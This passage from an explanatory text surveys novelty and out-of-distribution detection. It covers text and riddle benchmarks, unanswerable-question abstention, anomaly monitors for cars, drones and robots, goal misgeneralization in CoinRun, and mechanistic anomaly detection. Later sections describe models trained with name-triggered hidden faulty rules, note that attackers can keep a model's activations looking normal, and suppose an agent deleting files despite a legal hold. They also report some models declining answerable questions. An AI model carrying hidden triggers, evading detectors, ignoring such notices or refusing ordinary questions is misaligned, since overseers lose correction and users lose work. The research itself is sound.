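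*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) calls a change like the slang a background shift and a change like the voucher request a semantic shift. These correspond roughly to covariate shift and semantic novelty in images. Background features, such as topic, genre or formality, carry no information about the correct label. As with images, which features count as background depends on the labels. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift for a program that separates praise from complaints, but a semantic shift for one that sorts reviews by subject.

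Arora and colleagues split a text's features into a semantic part $\phi_s$ and a background part $\phi_b$, and assume that the two are independent. It follows that

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y),\qquad p(x)=p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b).$$

The left-hand formula no longer includes the background, so slang doesn't affect a perfect classifier's confidence. A density score responds to both semantic and background features. In a simulation with 40 semantic features and 160 background ones, confidence detected semantic shifts better than the density score did, presumably because the density score also included random variation in the 160 features that had not shifted. Real topics are rarely independent of labels, since some kinds of film get worse reviews than others.

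### What the word "not" costs

The usual density score for text is perplexity. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A detector treats high perplexity as a sign of novelty.

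If a model gives each of the six words in "The patient is allergic to penicillin" a probability of 1/20, the sentence's perplexity is 20. Inserting "not" before "allergic" reverses the meaning. If "not" has a probability of 1/10 and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity falls to 18.1, because "not" was easier to predict than the other words. The whole sentence becomes less probable, but the extra word adds only 3.3 bits of surprisal to the original 26.

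Changing the drug name in the note to benzylpenicillin, a form of the same drug, hardly changes the advice to the doctor. But if the model gives that word a probability of one in 100,000, the perplexity jumps to 83. In a 60-word report, the same substitution would raise it only from 20 to 23, so perplexity can miss even a very surprising word in a long text. Scoring the least probable word instead of the average would detect the drug name in the longer report, but it would still miss the "not".

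### Fourteen pairs of datasets

Arora and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on real text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the familiar texts and measured perplexity. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a classifier of similar size, and measured MSP. In 12 of their 14 pairs of datasets, the novel texts differed mainly in background, and in the other two they came from new classes. The researchers then tried "challenge" sets, which others had designed to cause classifiers to make mistakes.

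Several of the tests involve natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MultiNLI, SNLI and RTE are collections of such sentence pairs. These are some of the AUROC figures:

| Familiar texts | Novel texts | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news subjects | 36 other news subjects | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Four kinds of encyclopedia entry | Ten other kinds | 75.4% | 88.8% |
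| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 75.7% | 56.1% |
| MultiNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | The same, edited to reverse the verdict | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| MultiNLI | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 4.5% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | One word misspelled | 43.9% | 57.7% |

Perplexity did better than MSP on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all except MultiNLI and RTE, while MSP did better on both sets of new classes. Two pairs are weak evidence for a rule about meaning, and language models have since become far larger, but the results match what the formulas predict.

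Both scores did badly on most of the challenge sets. The antonym pairs show the likelihood paradox in text. The second sentence repeats nearly all of the first, and repetition is easy to predict, so perplexity rated these pairs as more familiar than ordinary ones about 95% of the time. The edited film reviews were hard because the people who edited them changed as little as possible. Even a classifier trained on word counts from both sets reached only 77.5% on the reviews, compared with at least 97% on the automatically generated sets.

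It is less clear that a detector should flag these texts, because a favourable review edited into a hostile one still belongs to a familiar class, and so does a contradiction made with an antonym. As with the handwritten 3 that became a 5, the failure would be giving the edited text its old label.

Another inference test, by Li and colleagues, needs the same care. They used BART, a language model trained to 96.3% accuracy on MultiNLI, and scored its uncertainty on two other datasets. FPR@95 was above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI, so the detector accepted nearly all of these inputs. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, and the classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on MultiNLI labeled 80.4% of SNLI correctly, compared with 84.8% of its own test set. Most warnings about SNLI would therefore have been needless. QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to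 a question, is closer to a new meaning, though a user would normally know that it was a different task.

### Familiar riddles with the trick removed

A chatbot has no fixed list of labels. When a question has familiar wording but a new meaning, the model may instead answer the older question it resembles.

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to solve. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles in this way, changing only a few words in most of them. They gave both versions to nine language models, ten times each, and to 100 people, who answered six riddles apiece. The shares of correct answers for people and some of the models were these:

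| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8% of the time they had looked for a trick. To see whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and told it to continue word for word. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower.

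Memorizing a riddle does not always lead to the mistake, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, but their scores on the altered versions differed by 51 points. All nine models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the scores are weak evidence of what they could do with time to check the wording. Newer models have since replaced several of them. Many of the altered riddles also still ended with "How is that possible?", which suggests there is a trick to find.

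Earlier studies found the same behavior in older models. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that they often gave the stock solution even though it no longer fitted. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to 158 school-level problems often cut models' scores by more than half. To test whether the models were mistaking the changes for typing errors and correcting them, the researchers told them that the problems were correct as written. This raised scores on the altered problems somewhat but generally lowered them on the originals.

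### Problems with a missing number

A question can also become unanswerable when a necessary fact is left out. A word problem that gives the number of toys Jones sold but not their price still reads like thousands of solvable ones.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, built a benchmark of 274 problems that each lack a necessary fact, and sorted responses into five kinds. In training, they gave a model a reward of 1 for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for answering with a formula that contains the unknown, and 0.3 for declining to answer. Stating an assumption and then answering earned −0.3, and silently inventing a value earned −1.

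Their results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, suggest that ordinary training in mathematics can make the problem worse. The first column is a score for the same five kinds of response, and the second is accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of solvable word problems:

| Training | Missing-premise score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.8 | 83.7% |
| Rewarded only for right answers to solvable problems | 8.7 | 93.9% |
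| Also rewarded for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Also rewarded for asking or giving a formula | 51.7 | 91.5% |

Training only on solvable problems gives a model no incentive to check whether a problem is solvable, and adding unsolvable ones creates that incentive. In a smaller experiment, raising the share of unsolvable problems in the training set from 10% to 50% increased the missing-premise score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 82.1%. The benchmark uses the same categories as the rewards, which favours the method trained on them.

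Sometimes a model's written reasoning mentions that a problem lacks necessary information, but the model answers anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a second model to check the reasoning for such mentions. After training on problems with missing premises, one version of Qwen3 recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%, so at least 18% of the gaps it recognised ended in an unsupported answer. The researchers then trained models to declare whether a question is answerable before solving it, and to stop immediately if it is not. These models abstained in almost every case where they recognised a gap.

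A model can overlook missing information it would otherwise report when a question supplies an unsupported number. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, compared two endings to the same problem, each with a question that added a fact not found in the original. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it could not work out the total without financial information. When the question added that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. Across four models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, the models objected to unsupported facts with a usable number 8 to 30 percentage points less often than to unusable facts.

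Accepting a price given by the person asking is normal in conversation, as Madiraju acknowledges, and nobody had told the models to use only the original text. Doing so matters more when the price comes from a search result or another program, which has no authority to stipulate it.

### Abstention in older and newer models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, contain a false premise, depend on opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others lack a necessary detail. For example, one question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight, and asks for the dose.

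The tests covered 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Those two often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's question) increased abstention. The measurements are somewhat noisy because the model that judged the responses agreed with people 88% of the time.

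Later models did better on only some parts of the benchmark. *TIAR* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained from 62.3% of the unanswerable mathematics problems and from none of the answerable ones. GPT-5.2 abstained from 67.9% of the unanswerable problems, according to Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*. On questions with a false premise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained 55.6% of the time.

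BullshitBench tests a related ability with 100 plausible-sounding nonsense questions on subjects such as law and medicine. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025 every model accepted the nonsense at least half the time, and that Claude models then began to object to more than 70% of it. Arena, a site that compares AI models, suggests that the ability comes from specific training choices rather than size or reasoning. However, Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* points out that the benchmark favours a clear refusal to engage, so a model that notices the flaw but responds in another style could lose marks.

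Willingness to refuse also seriously complicates tests of the newest models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

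Abstention is a yes-or-no signal, so its AUROC (counting ties as half) is

$$\tfrac12\big(1+a_{\text{unanswerable}}-a_{\text{answerable}}\big),$$

where each $a$ is the share of questions on which the model abstains. ChatGPT Astra's rate went from 63.0% to 74.1%, which gives an AUROC of 55.6%. It declined most of the altered questions, but it had declined nearly as many of the originals.

*EarthRecord* (2026) shows much better detection by some current models. The benchmark consists of questions about satellite images, 12 of which cannot be answered from the available evidence. Each model tried every question three times. "Recognition" questions, in the last column of this table, do have an answer:

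| Model | Abstained, evidence insufficient | Abstained, recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 runs | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 of 36 runs | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 runs | 0.0% |

The same formula gives Claude Opus 5.5 an AUROC of 96.5%. Other strong models declined to answer far more often. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of its runs on recognition questions, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of those questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time.

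Twelve unanswerable questions is a small sample, and the two tests require different abilities. A model can often detect that an image or a date is missing. To detect that the right choice is missing from a list, it has to identify the right answer, or at least rule out every choice listed.

### Signals that might reveal a new question

A developer could try to detect an unfamiliar question from its text, the model's internal features, how much the model's answers vary, or the model's response when asked whether the question is familiar.

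Perplexity can work better on an altered riddle than on an ordinary sentence. A model that has memorized the cowboy riddle might assign a high probability to "Sunday" at the end and only one in a thousand to "Monday". A detector that scores each word separately could flag this change. However, it would also flag a misprint in the same place, and it would miss a price left out of a word problem if the remaining sentence is ordinary.

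Hidden-state distance applies feature distance to the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. An altered riddle shares nearly all its words with the original, so their hidden states may be very close even if the model's features record the change. A rule trained on examples of solvable and unsolvable problems might do better than plain distance. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain, so in these cases the failure comes after the model has represented the difference.

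Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2024 for detecting hallucinations, measures disagreement among a model's own answers. The detector samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If $p(C)$ is the share of answers in group $C$, the score is

$$-\sum_C p(C)\log p(C).$$

Suppose a model answers the problem with the missing price ten times. It answers four times that the total can't be determined, three times $42, twice $28 and once $70. The semantic entropy is 1.28 nats, a strong sign that something is wrong. But if it answers the altered cowboy riddle ten times and always says that the horse is called Sunday, the entropy is zero. The samples come from a single model, so they share its blind spots even more fully than an ensemble's members do. The riddle experiments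 suggest this is a real risk, since nine in ten errors came from the same search for a trick.

High semantic entropy can also be harmless. Ten suggested names for a cat may all differ in meaning, which gives the maximum entropy for ten samples, $\ln 10$ (about 2.30 nats), even though the request is ordinary and every answer is acceptable.

The remaining option is to prompt the model to judge whether the question makes sense. This takes little compute and can draw on everything the model has learned, but simple versions have worked badly on small models. Madiraju prompted a model with about two billion parameters to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and correct rejection of contradictory ones fell from 30% to 5%. Tong and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to express uncertainty and got a missing-premise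 score of 9.6, compared with 51.7 after training. Better prompts or larger models may still work, and Claude Opus 5.5's results on satellite images show that a current model can do well when "insufficient evidence" is an accepted answer.

### False alarms on code and rare languages

A prompt can be unusual and still ask for something simple. Suppose a language model needs 3 bits per token for English and 6 bits for Welsh, which it has seen much less of. Its perplexity is then $2^3=8$ on English and $2^6=64$ on Welsh. A detector with a perplexity threshold of 30, chosen on English prompts, would flag nearly every Welsh request, including one for a pancake recipe. It would also flag computer code full of random strings, such as passwords or serial numbers, because nobody can predict the next character.

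Perplexity separated film reviews from business reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier trained on film reviews correctly classified 94.4% of the business reviews and 93.8% of the film reviews. Flagging the business reviews would have interrupted a classifier that was working normally, which MSP mostly avoided.

Disagreement has a similar weakness, as with the chess and music notation that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested. Semantic entropy avoids part of the problem by comparing the meanings of answers rather than their wording. But this requires a model that can compare meanings accurately in the language used. If it classifies two equivalent Welsh answers as different, the entropy rises.

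Engineers could set a separate threshold for each language or type of text if they have enough familiar examples of each. They could also compare the specialised model's score with a general model's, as in the likelihood ratios for images. If Welsh is equally hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out and the pancake recipe passes. The ratio would help little in the example of the patient with the allergy, because "not" is a common word and neither model would give it a low probability.

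## Systems that act: noticing that the situation has changed

A person usually reads a classifier's label or a chatbot's answer before anything happens. A self-driving car brakes as soon as its software decides to, so a warning helps only if it comes before the car acts. Novelty can also lie outside any single object. For a car that has learned to stop at red lights, a red light lying on the back of a truck has a new relation to the road, and a police officer waving cars through a red light changes the rule. On ice that just looks like a wet road, the usual braking has a different effect. If the passenger suddenly needs to go to a hospital instead of the office, the goal changes with no change in the view through the windscreen.

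Evidence of a change may also take time to build up. Tematelewo measured the trade-off between catching blocked rain gauges early and not sending technicians to working ones. Suppose a working gauge reports zero on 20% of the days when its neighbours report rain. An alarm after one such day would wrongly flag a fifth of the working gauges. Waiting for three in a row cuts that to 0.8% if the days are independent, but three rainy days could take months in a dry season. Some delay is acceptable for a rain network but not for a car.

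### Novelty in the world, in the observation and in the agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define novelty for systems that act. They separate the state of the world, $w$, from the observation $x=P(w)$ that the sensors deliver, and both of these from the agent's internal state, which determines its action. Let $E_t$ be all the world states the agent has met up to time $t$. A new state $\check w$ is a world novelty if

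$$\min_{w\in E_t} D_w(w,\check w)>\delta_w,$$

where $D_w$ measures how much two states differ for the task at hand and $\delta_w$ is a threshold. Observation novelty has the same form, but its measure $D_o$ compares only what reaches the sensors. Agent novelty means that the agent itself registers the input as new.

The three do not always occur together. A blocked rain gauge on a dry day is an imperceptible novelty, because the reading is the same as usual. If the difference reaches the sensors but the agent still treats the input as familiar, the novelty is ignored. A transmission glitch in a scene the agent has met before is a faux novelty, because nothing in the world has changed.

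Ignoring a novelty can be harmless. To measure the harm, Boult and colleagues use regret, the loss $\ell$ from the agent's action $a$ minus the loss from the best action $a^*$:

$$R(w,a)=\ell(w,a)-\ell(w,a^*).$$

The researchers illustrate this with CartPole, a simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright. The program observes the position and speed of the cart and pole, but not gravity or the strength of its own push. When they changed the strength of the push, the program's predictions got worse, but it kept the pole up as well as before over a wide range of strengths. A steady sideways force also made the predictions worse, and the program became worse at keeping the pole up. A detector based on prediction errors would flag both changes, though only the second calls for different behaviour.

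The framework leaves the hardest choice to its user, who must supply $D_w$ and $\delta_w$. Boult and colleagues say that in general only an oracle with access to the true state of the world could decide whether a state is novel. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) merges the framework's three spaces into one and also lets the user choose a measure that ignores changes irrelevant to the task.

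### Traffic lights on a truck

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from a real incident in which a Tesla was driving behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car, and the autopilot disengaged.

Suppose a detector checks each object separately and gets a maximum softmax probability of 0.98 for the truck and 0.97 for a traffic light. It correctly accepts both, because the labels are right and both objects are common on roads. The novelty is that the light is cargo and doesn't control traffic. The camera captures this difference, which makes it an ignored novelty in the terms of Boult and colleagues, provided that $D_o$ counts relations between objects as well as the objects themselves.

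Elhafsi and colleagues call such cases semantic anomalies. Like a box with two pushpins in one compartment, they consist of familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement. Their monitor works in three steps, twice a second:

1. An object detector looks for items from a long list of phrases, such as kinds of vehicle combined with "near the road" or "on the bridge".
2. A program inserts the phrases it finds into a prompt, which asks whether anything in the scene could confuse the car.
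3. A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, reasons through the objects and answers.

They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on reconstructions of the truck, on billboards that showed a stop sign, and on strange objects in the next lane, such as a boat or an elephant. For comparison they ran two conventional detectors on the features or outputs of an object detector. One was Mahalanobis distance and the other was SCOD, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. The shares of anomalies caught, and of ordinary observations wrongly flagged, were these:

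| | Language-model monitor | SCOD | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | 94% | 13% | 31% |
| Traffic light on a truck | 84% | 63% | 47% |
| Strange object | 100% | 7% | 67% |
| False alarms, all drives | 22% | 7% | 21% |

SCOD did best on the truck, possibly only because the simulated truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's vision system often failed to recognise.

The scoring favors monitors that raise many alarms. The researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised even one alert while it was in view, but they counted false alarms per observation. At two observations a second, a false alarm rate of 22% means an alarm about every 2.3 seconds. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The Mahalanobis detector had the same advantage and almost the same false alarm rate,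 but it caught only 48% of anomalies overall.

A second run provides better evidence. The researchers replaced the object detector's phrases with correct descriptions, and the language model then caught all 50 anomalies with a false alarm rate of 8%. Most of its earlier errors had therefore come from the detector's phrases, such as "an image of a stop sign on a billboard" for a real stop sign.

This dependence on descriptions is also the monitor's main weakness. On ordinary drives, it flagged only 9% of the vision system's misidentifications and raised false alarms 42% of the time. SCOD caught 80% of those errors with 46% false alarms. A car would need both, because the monitor can detect when a correct label is misleading in its setting, while SCOD catches doubtful labels.

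### A quick check before a slow one

A drone or a fast car may not have time to wait for a language model's reasoning. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore split the work in two. A small model first turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers, $e_t$, and a program compares it with the lists $e_i$ from earlier, uneventful trips. The simplest score is

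$$s(e_t)=-\max_i \cos\angle(e_i,e_t),$$

so a scene scores as novel if it resembles nothing on record. The threshold accepts 95% of past experiences. Only a scene that crosses it goes to a large language model, which decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and which escape plan to use.

On a computer small enough for a drone, finding the objects and embedding the description took about 0.05 seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds to give a step-by-step answer, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. At 2.5 metres per second, a drone travels 13 centimetres during the quick check, almost 8 metres while it waits for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 metres while it waits for GPT-4.

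The controller allows for this delay by always planning several escape routes that begin with the same few moves. When the quick check raises an alarm, the drone starts on those shared moves, which usually slow it down, and every route stays available until the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that if an escape route exists at the start, one will always exist, and that the drone will reach the chosen safe area within a fixed time. The proof assumes that the answer arrives before a deadline, and it doesn't cover a wrong answer or an anomaly that the quick check misses.

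In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the safe area that the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that began planning an escape only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, about half the time GPT-3.5 Turbo later needed on the real drone. Faster models would help, but the deadline has to match whichever model is in use.

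The slow stage exists because many anomalies are harmless. In one test flight, a keyboard on the ground triggered the quick check, and the language model correctly had the drone land anyway. In a text-based test about an air taxi, GPT-4 recommended a safety measure for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

The researchers also tried several versions of the quick check on the CARLA scenes:

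| What the check compared | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct object lists, small text model (MPNet) | 69% | 5% |
| Correct object lists, larger text model (Mistral) | 95% | 5% |
| Camera images, CLIP | 86% | 5% |
| Camera images, CLIP, routes not seen before | 99% | 57% |

In the third row, the record of past trips included the same routes without the anomalies. When Sinha and colleagues removed those trips, CLIP's false alarms rose from 5% to 57%, because its features mix scenery with meaning and new streets looked like anomalies. The text versions avoided this problem because a list of objects leaves out the scenery, but they were given object lists without errors.

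### Robots that go wrong partway through a task

Monitors that reason about meaning work less well when failures have no clear cause. Elhafsi and colleagues also tested their monitor on a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. They added objects that might confuse the arm, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of the confusing objects and 16% of the neutral ones, while a detector based on reconstruction error flagged 51% and 24%. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object, often by reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table.

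Recent work therefore monitors the robot's behaviour as well as the scene. Much of it concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on runs labelled as successes or failures. The detector computes a failure score at every step and is meant to work on tasks the robot was not trained on. *SAFE* sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction. In the simplest version, an engineer ranks the peak scores of, say, 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm.

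That guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same source as the 99, so new lighting or a new table could break it. It also sets no minimum for the share of failures caught. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered versions of a scene can make such detectors more reliable when conditions change.

A label for a whole run also doesn't show whether the alarm came in time. If a robot reaches for the wrong cup after 4 seconds and knocks it over after 12, an alarm at 11 seconds still counts as a detected failure. Researchers went through recordings frame by frame for *FailureSpot* (2026) and marked the moment when the robot first clearly left its task, for example by missing its target or getting stuck. With these marks, they can plot accuracy against how early the warning comes.

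*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which needs no examples of failure. Its first check compares successive plans. For example, one of the robot models in *FailureSpot* plans 50 moves, carries out 5 and plans again, so each plan overlaps with the last by 45 moves. Sharp disagreement over those 45 moves suggests that something is wrong. A robot that steadily reaches for the wrong cup would pass this check, because its plans agree. Sentinel's second check therefore gives video of the robot to a vision-language model and asks about progress on the task. Lack of progress takes time to show, so this check can't give a warning before the first mistake.

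In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to warn of failure before the robot moves. One network learns from successful and failed runs to recognise signs of failure in camera images. Another takes the robot's proposed action and predicts how those signs will change. The method therefore tests the action's likely consequences, where the ice on the road would show up, rather than the present scene alone. Liu and colleagues report a good balance between accuracy and early warning, in simulation and on real robots. Since both networks learn from past runs, they could still miss a consequence unlike any in those runs.

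### A coin in the wrong place

In the truck example, the car applied a rule that its designers had intended. Training can also leave a system with a goal that nobody intended, even without unusual inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts on the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall.

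The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters skilfully, but it generally went past the coin and continued to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished between them.

Collecting the coin is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing it, because the coin is often in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline in 55.50%, and suggests that the small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

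Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Over 950 images, its estimate was highest near the end of the level, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference. The part that chooses actions had learned something different. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, moving away from the spot where the critic's estimate was highest.

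A little variety in training largely prevents the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters before they would think to vary it.

### What a detector registers when the coin moves

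*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a novelty detector could make the agent stop and ask for help. Whenever the detector's score crossed a threshold, a second agent, trained with moved coins, chose the next move. The paper tested each method on 1,000 levels.

Five of the methods used measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as the entropy and the largest logit. With each of them, the agent collected more coins than it did without help. But it rarely asked for help when it came to the coin. It mostly asked at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, after it had already run past the coin.

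Two more methods used Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region around familiar inputs and flags inputs outside it. One applied it to the raw image and the other to the agent's features. Both did better than the uncertainty methods, but only about as well as asking at random moments. The coin covers few pixels, so moving it changes the raw image much less than a new background does.

Trinh and colleagues tested how much better a detector could do by training two helpers on the levels with moved coins, which a real detector would not have to train on. The helper that received raw images asked for advice 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The helper that received the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. This helper had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

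Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all. If so, the representation has lost the information, as it did when a network sorting aeroplanes, cats and trucks could not tell a dog from a cat. A probe trained to locate the coin would test this more directly, because the second helper was rewarded for collecting coins and ledges may have been the easier cue.

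Even a perfect detector of misplaced coins would show only that the scene had changed, not which goal the agent was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether some goal explains an agent's path better than a fixed habit of movement does. In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the old location was pursuing a goal, and a 7% probability for an agent that had memorised its moves. The test requires a list of possible goals, and it can't serve as a warning because it also requires a completed path.

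### Agents that act through text

A language-model agent can face the same kinds of change while it reads files and runs commands. Suppose a company has an agent delete customer files older than a year every week. Then a lawyer tells everyone that the company must keep all files for a court case. The command, the folder and the files look the same as last week, so perplexity and feature distance barely change, even though deleting the files is now forbidden and could destroy evidence.

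If the notice never reaches the agent, the novelty is imperceptible and no detector inside the agent can help. The agent may also read the notice and delete the files anyway, in which case the novelty is ignored. Models often answered the altered riddles as if nothing had changed, which gives some reason to expect this second failure. Claude Opus 5.5's results on satellite images give some reason for optimism.

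Neither result settles whether an agent will stop halfway through a job. Both tests presented the whole question at once, and the answer changed nothing outside the conversation. A direct test would run the same job with and without the lawyer's notice and record whether the agent pauses before the first deletion. Both runs are needed because an agent that asks for permission every week would pause even if it hadn't noticed the change.

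### Asking whether an output arose for the usual reasons

A detector could check how the model produced its output instead of whether the input is strange. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. In all the training examples, the diamond appears on screen because it is there. If a thief swaps it for a fake, the model predicts the same picture, but for a different reason. The detector would use trusted examples to find the normal reason, then check whether it still explains a new prediction.

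ARC distinguishes this from looking for odd inputs, since a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. ARC also admits that it does not yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation". In a later outline, it lists the technique as an optional part of its research.

Experiments have used rougher substitutes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. These were the AUROC figures on four of the tasks, averaged over detectors, with the best detector in brackets:

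| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% (100%) | 93.2% (100%) |
| Multiplication | 88.6% (100%) | 92.1% (100%) |
| City populations | 90.9% (98.7%) | 49.4% (58.1%) |
| Sentiment | 48.8% (76.0%) | 52.8% (74.1%) |

No detector worked on every task and model, although both models had learned the faulty rule on all four tasks, so there was something to detect in every case. The population task had an extra difficulty because the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions with Alice-like names and "false" for all the hard ones. Trying more kinds of detector helped little, since those that used the models' activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

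Mahalanobis distance still reached 82.8% with Mistral on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer. This supports the basic idea, because it was detecting more than wrong answers. But it may have been detecting the names. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and scores on most tasks fell when the researchers added more.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations, because an attacker can train a model to keep them looking normal. They nudge the model's weights many times and record how the loss changes on trusted examples $z_i$ and on the new input $x$, using the model's own answer $\hat y$ as the label. The score combines the correlations

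$$\operatorname{corr}_{\mathbf w}\big(\ell(z_i;\mathbf w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;\mathbf w)\big)$$

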